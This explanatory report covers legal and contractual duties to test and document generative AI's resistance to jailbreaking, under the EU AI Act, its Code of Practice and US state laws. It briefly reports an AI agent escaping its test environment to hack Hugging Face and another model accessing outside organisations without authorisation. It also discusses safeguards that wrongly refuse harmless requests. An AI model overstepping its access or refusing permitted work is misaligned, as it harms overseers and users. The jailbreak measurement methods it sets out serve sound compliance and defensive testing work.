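# Legal and contractual duties to test and document generative AI's resistance to jailbreaking

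## What is a jailbreak, and what kinds of rule apply?

Generative AI models produce text, images, code and other material from a user's instructions. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, and add filters and other controls for the same purpose. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that a user gives a model to get output those safeguards are meant to prevent. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York now place duties on the developers of the most capable models. Some of these duties mention jailbreaks by name, but more often they apply to jailbreaks by implication. Suppliers, customers and standards bodies have added their own rules, and developers publish promises about how they will test.

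These rules cover different attacks and bind different parties, and a developer can fully satisfy one while failing another. They differ too much to be treated as a single "duty to red-team", where red-teaming is a form of testing in which people or automated tools act as attackers.

### Jailbreaks and neighbouring attacks

One way to keep jailbreaks apart from similar attacks is to ask what the attacker controls. That is the principle behind NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, and controls only what goes into the conversation. (Official definitions vary, and some turn on what the attacker intends rather than on whether the attempt works.)

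In a prompt injection, a third party usually hides instructions in a web page, document or other material that the model will read while working for the user. NIST explains that this is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The person harmed is often the user, whose files or accounts the model may be handling. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection. It also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the instructions of the company that built the product, and some jailbreaks take that form. The indirect kind should be kept separate from jailbreaking.

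Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can train away its refusals, so that it complies without cleverly worded prompts. This requires control of the model itself, which the developer may have granted by selling fine-tuning as a service or by releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights (numerical parameters) anyone can download. Someone who steals a model's weights can also run it without the developer's filters.

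The rules broadly separate resistance to jailbreaking from protection against the theft of model weights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), a voluntary document for companies subject to the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. A separate commitment on security covers weight theft. It ends once the developer releases the parameters for download, and it exempts any model less capable than one that is already freely downloadable. California Senate Bill 53 (2025), in AGORA's copy of the text, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights separately from how they mitigate catastrophic risks. Its provisions on safety frameworks do not mention jailbreaks, but resistance to them bears on whether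 a developer's mitigations are adequate.

### The layers of safeguard, and who controls them

Commercial services seldom rely on a model's refusals alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts of how such a service is protected. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, then runs classifiers, which are smaller models that sort content by type. A fast classifier flags conversations on dangerous biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics, and a slower "safety reasoner" decides whether to block the response. For some higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while another check runs. OpenAI also monitors accounts, which can lead to bans, and reserves the most sensitive capabilities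 for vetted users.

The model's developer, the company that builds a product on the model, and the end user share control of these layers. In the common arrangement, where the developer hosts the model and sells access to it, control is divided roughly as follows.

| Safeguard | Model's developer | Company building a product | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Decides what the model should refuse and trains it | Can add its own instructions, and can retrain the model if the developer sells fine-tuning | Controls only the conversation |
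| Input and output filters | Builds and runs them | Often chooses how strict they are, and can add more | No control |
| Account monitoring | Reviews traffic and restricts or bans accounts | Can label traffic so that the developer can single out one end user | Can lose access |
| Restricted access | Sets the conditions and vets applicants | Applies for its staff | May have to prove identity |

A developer's jailbreak test may describe a configuration that no customer runs. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which govern the use of Google's models in other companies' products, make the customer responsible for choosing suitable safety settings, while Google keeps the right to review applications with looser ones. Microsoft filters prompts and answers on its Azure OpenAI service, but it trained and tested the text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight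 languages, and it tells customers to do their own testing for their application.

The table's distinctions between layers don't apply to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the parameters controls every layer and can remove the refusals and leave the filters off. The European Commission's code accounts for this by requiring mitigations to suit "the model's release and distribution strategy".

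### One request, followed through

Suppose a company sells a laboratory assistant built on another developer's model, and a user asks it how to improve the yield of a toxin. Normally, a filter recognises the subject and sends the conversation for closer inspection, and the model declines to answer. If the model started to answer, an output filter could stop the text before the user read it. The attempt is also added to the account's history, and after several attempts the developer may restrict or close the account.

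If a user finds an input that gets real help from the model, the jailbreak has overcome the refusal training, but the service's output filter may still block the answer. OpenAI's published jailbreak scores for Astra come from tests of the model alone, with the production safeguards off, and the company states that they measure only one layer. *Path to Astra* (2026), a note OpenAI issued two days before the system card, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates do not measure how likely an attacker on the live service is to get a working answer.

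A tester's record of the toxin request would need, at a minimum, the exact inputs in order, the number of attempts, the model version, the product company's instructions and filter settings, and which safeguards were switched on. It would also show what each layer did and include the output, with a judgement, under a rule fixed beforehand, of whether the output contained the prohibited help. The share of attempts that succeed under such a rule is the attack success rate. OpenAI collects much of this from the outside firms it hires. It asks them to submit the full sequence of an attack so that its staff can reproduce it, and shows them at which stage the safeguards blocked an attempt.

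Rating a jailbreak's severity takes more judgement. OpenAI looks first at how much prohibited content the jailbreak unlocks, and then at how much it reduces the model's competence, since some jailbreaks yield compliant but poor answers. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, one method that defeats a safeguard across most prohibited requests in a domain. OpenAI is less worried about a single biological answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesises that a person trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That hypothesis is reasonable, but a tester working for a regulator might well count the single answer as a failure.

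The record should also give the user's level of access, because what counts as prohibited depends on it. An exploit that Astra is meant to provide to a vetted defender is a safeguard failure if a user with standard access gets it. In an OpenAI evaluation that called for proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of a software flaw), Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access scheme for vetted defenders.

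### Five sources of duty

A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". These are the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations are among them. California's act puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group's annual revenue is over $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so a jailbreak that produces abusive text does not qualify.

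A code of practice is less binding than legislation. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, stresses that companies may decline to sign the EU code but must still comply with the Act. Regulators will treat adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, and a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Even for such a company, CSET expects the code to indicate how much rigour the regulator is looking for.

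Technical standards and guidelines set out methods or define terms, but do not by themselves oblige anyone to follow them. NIST, for example, describes its taxonomy of attacks as voluntary guidelines, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

Contracts bind only the parties to them, and they can place duties about jailbreaks on either the customer or the supplier. The Gemini terms, for example, forbid customers to try to bypass Google's safety features. A supplier has a contractual duty to test its model and hand over the results only if the customer gets that duty included in the contract.

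The last kind of rule is a developer's own published commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. Unless a law or contract makes such a policy binding, the company can rewrite it or choose not to follow it.

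California now requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Its legislature had observed that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Another firm, Davis Polk, reports that New York's RAISE Act contains the same requirement in the same words. Developers still write their own commitments, but a public authority can now enforce them. California also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A careless sentence about safeguards in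 a system card can therefore carry legal risk too.

Standards can gain legal force in a similar way. Article 55 calls for evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which gives a standard some legal weight once a suitable one exists. In California, a developer's framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A contract can also make a named standard binding by including it as a term.

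### Testing, documenting and reaching a level

Article 55's phrase about adversarial testing requires a developer to test its model and document the results, but it sets no pass mark. A developer that attacks its own model before release, finds that one attempt in three succeeds, and records this accurately has done both. Recital 114, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets no pass mark either. It adds that evaluation should take place in particular before the model first goes on the market, and that the testing may be internal or independent "as appropriate".

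Whether the developer may release the model depends on a different duty, the one to mitigate systemic risks. For signatories of the code, the "sufficiently robust" standard is part of this duty. The European Commission sets no numerical threshold for it. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, justify them, and leave a safety margin for the chance that somebody will circumvent the mitigations. CSET sees value in setting the criteria beforehand, because a company then cannot loosen them when a launch is near, but it notes that the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

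A law could not sensibly require complete resistance to jailbreaking. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model based on deep learning, the technique behind all current generative AI systems, and aims to make them slow and costly to find. Any legal requirement would have to set a degree of resistance, such as the number of hours of expert effort or the number of attempts a model must withstand.

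A company can keep the record of its testing to itself, give it to a regulator or publish it. Signatories of the EU code send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, a confidential Model Report that covers how they ran and scored their evaluations and the limitations of their mitigations. The public gets at most a summary. In California, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and may do so inside a system card, but the statute prescribes no particular test. If a developer promises in its framework to run a jailbreak test before every release, skipping one is a violation, but if it promises only a general review of safeguards, it is much harder to say what omission would be a violation.

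## What can a jailbreak test prove?

One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but failed attempts don't prove that it will hold, and even a thousand of them are evidence only about the kinds of attack the tester tried. Developers usually sum up their tests in an attack success rate. A developer could record such a rate accurately, fulfil its duty under Article 55 to document adversarial testing, and still leave a regulator unable to tell how well the safeguards work.

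### What the rate counts

A published attack success rate is usually the share of prohibited requests that succeeded, whether the researcher tried each one once or many times. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of tries matters by re-examining a comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. One method scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method collected 392 answers to each request, under 49 different settings of the model, and submitted the most promising one for judgement. The other method collected only one answer to each request. Even a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the 89% and 31% scores measure different things.

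The same team then put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the study that had supplied those requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, although with a different grader. Much of the apparent success of jailbreak methods may therefore come from repeated attempts.

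An attack success rate is meaningful only if the tester records the model version, the filters and the rule for judging success, and also sets the list of prohibited requests, the number of attempts allowed per request, and the attacker's skill, time and budget.

It is easy to choose the wrong requests for a jailbreak test. One list of 160 requests was supposed to breach AI companies' usage policies, but some only asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that of the ten requests under "political activities", one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were harmless. When a test includes harmless requests, a model that sensibly answers one is counted as jailbroken.

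The attacker's persistence within a conversation matters too, and its effect is hard to predict from single-prompt results. Cisco, which sells network and security products, attacked 15 models both with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 2.74% with single prompts and 24.68% over several turns. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro the rate rose by more than 54 percentage points, but for three Amazon models it fell.

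Cisco also found that one setting can change the result substantially. The multi-turn success rate against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 points lower with reasoning mode on than with it off. A person using the model through another company's product may not know which mode is running. They may not know which filters are running either, and OpenAI's published jailbreak scores for Astra exclude the effect of filters.

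The rule for judging success has to specify how much help counts as a success. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that starts from how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that takes the attacker no further gets the lowest rating, zero, however easily it works. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, this jailbreak would have been serious. Today it rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw. An attack success rate would count the jailbreak as one success in both cases.

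### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a tester has fixed all of this, makes *n* attempts and never succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Three hundred attempts without a success therefore do not rule out a true rate of up to about 1%.

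A few successes raise the bound. If three of 3,000 attempts succeed, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the bound is about 0.26%. At that true rate, a tester would see three or fewer successes only 5% of the time.

Even at such low rates, an attacker who keeps trying can have a high chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a true rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, which a simple script can make. The table shows what different test results leave possible.

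| Test result | 95% upper bound on the rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, if the true rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 successes in 3,000 | 0.26% | 92% |
| 0 successes in 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0 successes in 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

A tester needs about 60,000 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding. A team of people typing prompts can't make that many attempts, so the tester needs automated tools.

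All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but in real tests they often aren't, because many tend to be variations of the same method. If 3,000 attempts consist of 30 methods, each reworded 100 times, and the rewordings of a method mostly fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent attempts would. The bound is then close to 10%, rather than the 0.1% implied by treating all 3,000 as independent.

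Some requests are also harder to jailbreak than others, which an average success rate does not show. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of a model's answers. The average chance of success on a single try stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness. This happened because many nearly hopeless requests had gained a small chance of success on each try, which adds up over 49 tries.

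Attempts on a live service are not independent. The chance of success rises if the attacker learns from each refusal and falls, possibly to zero, if the developer restricts the attacker's account. After the first success the calculation is no longer useful, because the attacker can reuse the jailbreak or publish it until the developer blocks it.

### The grader's mistakes

Nobody reads 60,000 answers. Testers usually leave the judging to an automated grader, either a classifier trained for the task or a general chat model with grading instructions, and its mistakes go straight into the result. Two error rates matter: the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real successes it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is

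reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

If 1% of a model's answers are real jailbreak successes, a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3% would give a success rate of about 3.9%, almost four times the true rate. Real successes contribute 0.9 percentage points and harmless answers 2.97, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged answers are real successes. The same test would give a rate of 3% for a model that never gave prohibited help.

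A tester who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards and recover the 1%. But a grader's error rates vary from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that are equally easy to jailbreak, each with a true rate of 50%, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. If the grader's errors are mostly false alarms on the first model and mostly misses on the second, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%. A customer who used these figures to choose between the models would be relying on a difference that doesn't exist.

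Actual graders can be much worse than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated graders with human majority votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the answers that people had labelled harmful, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three chat models used as graders raised few false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. A tester using the worst of them would miss 94% of successful jailbreaks and might conclude that a vulnerable model was secure.

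Chat-model graders are also easy to fool. Surrounding a harmful answer with innocent-sounding text, without changing the harmful part, reversed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. Much of that effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start. A test that uses these graders may therefore fail to count jailbreaks in which the model politely refuses and then complies.

False alarms accumulate when the test allows many attempts per request and counts any flagged answer as a success. With a false-positive rate of 3%, a model that never fails has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts, if the errors are independent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), best-of-N, an attack that resubmits a request many times with small random changes, appeared to be the strongest. It came last after a correction for the grader's false alarms. *A Coin Flip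 for Safety* proposes continuing to collect flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If there are few flagged answers, experts can read them all, although this will not find the successes that the grader missed.

### Attackers who adapt

Even a flawless grader can only score the attacks that the tester runs. Many tests use a fixed list of known attacks and report the average success rate, which is a poor guide to what a determined attacker will achieve. If 99 of 100 known attacks never work and one always does, the average is 1%, but an attacker who tries the whole list will find the one that works and use it every time.

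A fixed list of prompts also becomes less useful over time, because developers can train against it. OpenAI generated its fixed test from attacks on its earlier models, and expected those models to do badly on it. To check that Astra had learned more than the particular attacks in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. That is a sensible precaution, but the prompts still don't change in response to Astra's answers.

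A real attacker can study a defence and design an attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences aimed mainly at prompt injection and measured success rates as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones.

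In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, automated attackers read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. The company reports the results by the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes at *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. A regulator would ask how much effort a capable attacker needs to succeed, and results reported this way come closer to answering that.

### How long experts need

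The UK government's AI Security Institute measures that effort in hours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of work with more than 30 of the most capable AI systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had attacked. The prohibited information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as it would have been if the model had no safeguards.

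However, jailbreaks were taking longer to find. The Institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. They found one in the earlier model in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later model took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new method. The Institute attributes progress of this kind to extra layers of safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

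This is not a general trend, because biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects and progress elsewhere was much slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the Institute's red team, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, the Institute found almost no correlation between a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into its defences.

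In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, hours of expert labour will become a less useful measure. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour result concerned a different subject, and hacking is harder to separate from legitimate work, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened.

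A figure such as "seven hours" comes from one search by one team, and a luckier team might have finished in two. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer. It also warns that the fact that a model answers doesn't show that a novice could use the answer.

### What a higher cost buys, and who pays for it

Stronger defences can be worth the money even if every system can eventually be jailbroken, because most attackers have limited time, skill and patience. Some will give up, and those who persist will make more suspicious requests, which the developer may notice. The AI Security Institute points out that a dangerous capability tends to become cheaper over time, so other developers will eventually offer it, perhaps without safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models can still delay widespread misuse, which gives governments and companies a period to prepare, sometimes called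 an "adaptation buffer".

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the California research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to jailbreak four leading models. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, wrote a tool to recombine them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. For xAI's Grok 4.5, it estimated that an attacker using the tool would spend $58 to find a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding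 one with the tool would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI cautions that the comparison does not certify any model as safe. It held some attacks back, and its prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The comparison is still more useful than most because FAR.AI tested every model with the same attacks under the same conditions.

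The argument from cost has a weakness, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. A developer that raises the cost of jailbreaking its model to $14,000 achieves little if a competitor's model offers comparable help for $58. The harm prevented by making a safeguard expensive to break depends partly on what else is available, and neither FAR.AI nor the Institute has estimated that harm.

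Stricter safeguards can also block legitimate requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so a jailbreak score means little unless the tester also reports how often the same configuration refuses harmless requests. Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests. Its cyber filters for Claude Fable 5 include what it calls a "safety margin", which means they block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and accepts that the filters will block more legitimate work.

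SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra for OpenAI. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A biologist with ordinary questions would notice that increase, though many people would think the extra protection justifies it.

The trade-off between handling dangerous requests safely and answering harmless ones isn't fixed, however. In its own biology test, OpenAI scored models on how safely they handled the most severe requests and how rarely they refused harmless ones. From Sol to Astra, the safety score rose from 94.3% to 99.8% and the score on harmless requests fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. But GPT-5.5, which came before both, had scored only 95.8% and 91.7%. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, so better training can evidently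 reduce both kinds of error.

Developers can also be stricter with some users than with others. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary for cyber requests and applies it to accounts it considers higher-risk. Those users lose most of the help Astra gives everyone else with dual-use requests, which are useful to both attackers and defenders.

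## What does European Union law require?

The AI Act's explicit duty of adversarial testing is in Article 55(1)(a). It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and to document the results. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model or an AI system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provision does not use the words "jailbreak" or "safeguard", so it is somewhat unclear exactly what a provider has to attack.

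### Abilities, safeguards or both?

A tester may attack a model to measure its abilities, for instance whether it could help somebody make a nerve agent without safeguards. A tester may also want to know whether the safeguards would keep that help from an ordinary user. It is best to remove the safeguards for the first test, but they have to be in place for the second.

Article 55 requires adversarial testing "of the model", which seems best read as covering both dangerous abilities and safeguards, including filters and account monitoring. A provider must test with a view to mitigating systemic risks as well as identifying them, and it cannot know that a safeguard mitigates a risk until somebody has tried to get past it. A provider that wanted to do as little as possible could rely on a narrower reading, since filters and account monitoring arguably belong to the service around the model.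 It could then measure dangerous abilities, perhaps attack the refusal training, and leave the rest untested. Neither Article 55 nor recital 114 settles which reading is correct.

On either reading, the duty covers only systemic risk. The EU AI Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. A jailbreak that produces working instructions for a pathogen fits this definition, but one that makes a model insult a customer does not, even if it works reliably.

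The Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A provider can contest it when notifying the Commission of the model, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable. The threshold may now be too low. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers these models, was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In an accompanying statement, the independent experts who led the drafting cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

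Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies established outside the EU, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

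The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. The Commission can itself also evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a risk. On 11 September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

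The European Commission's power to request documents is probably the one most relevant to records of jailbreak tests. Under *Article 91*, as published online by the Commission, it may request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Article 55 and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that leaves its worst results out of the documentation therefore risks a fine for the omission, even if its safeguards turn out to be adequate.

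Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, and found the Office's approach before August very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes questions about protection against model theft, the access that providers give to outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The last three topics are relevant to jailbreaks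 because outside evaluators often attack safeguards and monitoring can reveal successful attacks.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, connects the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had considered the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. As described, neither incident began with a user jailbreaking a model, so they may not clarify what jailbreak testing Article 55 requires.

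The enforcement reported so far consists of requests for information, and the Commission has few staff for more laborious work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100. A unit of 36 could try thoroughly to jailbreak a few models, but it could hardly do so for every release by every provider. In most cases the Commission will have to rely on the providers' own records.

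### Testing under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns Article 55's one sentence into a procedure, and it clearly requires companies that sign it to test both a model's abilities and its safeguards. For example, if a signatory is preparing to release a model that could help a novice produce a dangerous toxin without its safeguards, it must test both that ability and the safeguards.

The signatory first writes scenarios in which the model might contribute to large-scale harm. It must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model, along with any other systemic risks it identifies. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability. It puts these tiers and an outline of the safeguards each tier requires in a document called a Framework, which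 it must complete at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

Signatories then measure what the model can do. Appendix 3.2 requires them to match at least the "model elicitation capabilities" of the misusers in their scenarios. Elicitation means getting the most out of a model, for example with better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or fine-tuning. If the scenario involves a trained chemist who has a month, a tester who types a few questions and stops at the first refusal has not met this requirement. The requirement applies to all evaluations in the full assessment before release, including those of safeguards. Signatories may also run quicker automated checks during development that do not meet it.

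Signatories write the scenarios themselves, and this is the weak point because a company can make its test easier by imagining a less skilled attacker. The Code is much more specific about people who might steal a model's weights. Signatories must protect the weights against, among others, a team comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and already have major attack infrastructure. The Code has no such description of people who might jailbreak a model, though it could easily have specified their hours, budget and level of scientific training.

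Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to assess how effective their safety mitigations are, including under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. They must consider whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The breadth and depth of the tests depend on how much the case for releasing the model relies on the safeguards. A model with too little chemical knowledge to be dangerous may need few jailbreak tests. The tests would have to be extensive in the toxin example, where the case for release depends almost entirely on the model's refusals and the filters.

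Some of the Code's requirements for evaluations address problems that make attack success rates hard to interpret. Evaluations must be reproducible and have both internal validity (the results are accurate for the setting in which the tester obtained them) and external validity (the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside that setting). The Code's glossary suggests ways to show internal validity, including large enough samples, tests of statistical significance, and repeated runs with prompts and safeguards of different strengths, but a signatory may show it in other ways. Still, an attack success rate reported without the number of attempts or the configuration would be difficult to defend as an evaluation that meets these standards.

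Testers must have adequate time, computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, which covers designing, running and analysing an evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model, so a serious team with 20 days might well succeed. The signatory would then have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough despite the jailbreak.

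That decision depends on the "sufficiently robust" standard in Measure 5.1, which the Code never defines, and on the signatory's own criteria for acceptable risk under Measure 4.1, which include a safety margin for circumvention. For example, a signatory might decide that the risk is acceptable if an expert would need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak for toxins, and then add a margin by requiring that its own testers fail to find one in 80 hours. The Code does not prescribe either figure or require signatories to measure robustness in hours.

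If the risk is not acceptable under those criteria, Measure 4.2 bars the signatory from proceeding. The signatory must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. It must also improve the mitigations and repeat the assessment. The signatory therefore has to meet a standard that it sets itself, but the AI Office can object that the standard is too low.

Signatories continue to test and monitor their models after release for signs that the risk has become unacceptable. The Code suggests methods such as paying outsiders who report weaknesses ("bug bounties") and collecting information about breaches of the rules for using the model. Signatories must normally also involve independent external evaluators, both before and after release. They may skip this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the model must score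 no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and its provider must not know of any difference in safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially. A new version of the toxin model with the same knowledge but noticeably weaker refusals would not qualify.

### What goes into the record

A signatory sets out the results in its Model Report, which it files with the AI Office through the European Commission's secure EU SEND platform. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and to describe how the signatory ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's abilities. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model's abilities are fully elicited. For the toxin example, this comparison would show how much of the case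 for release depends on safeguards.

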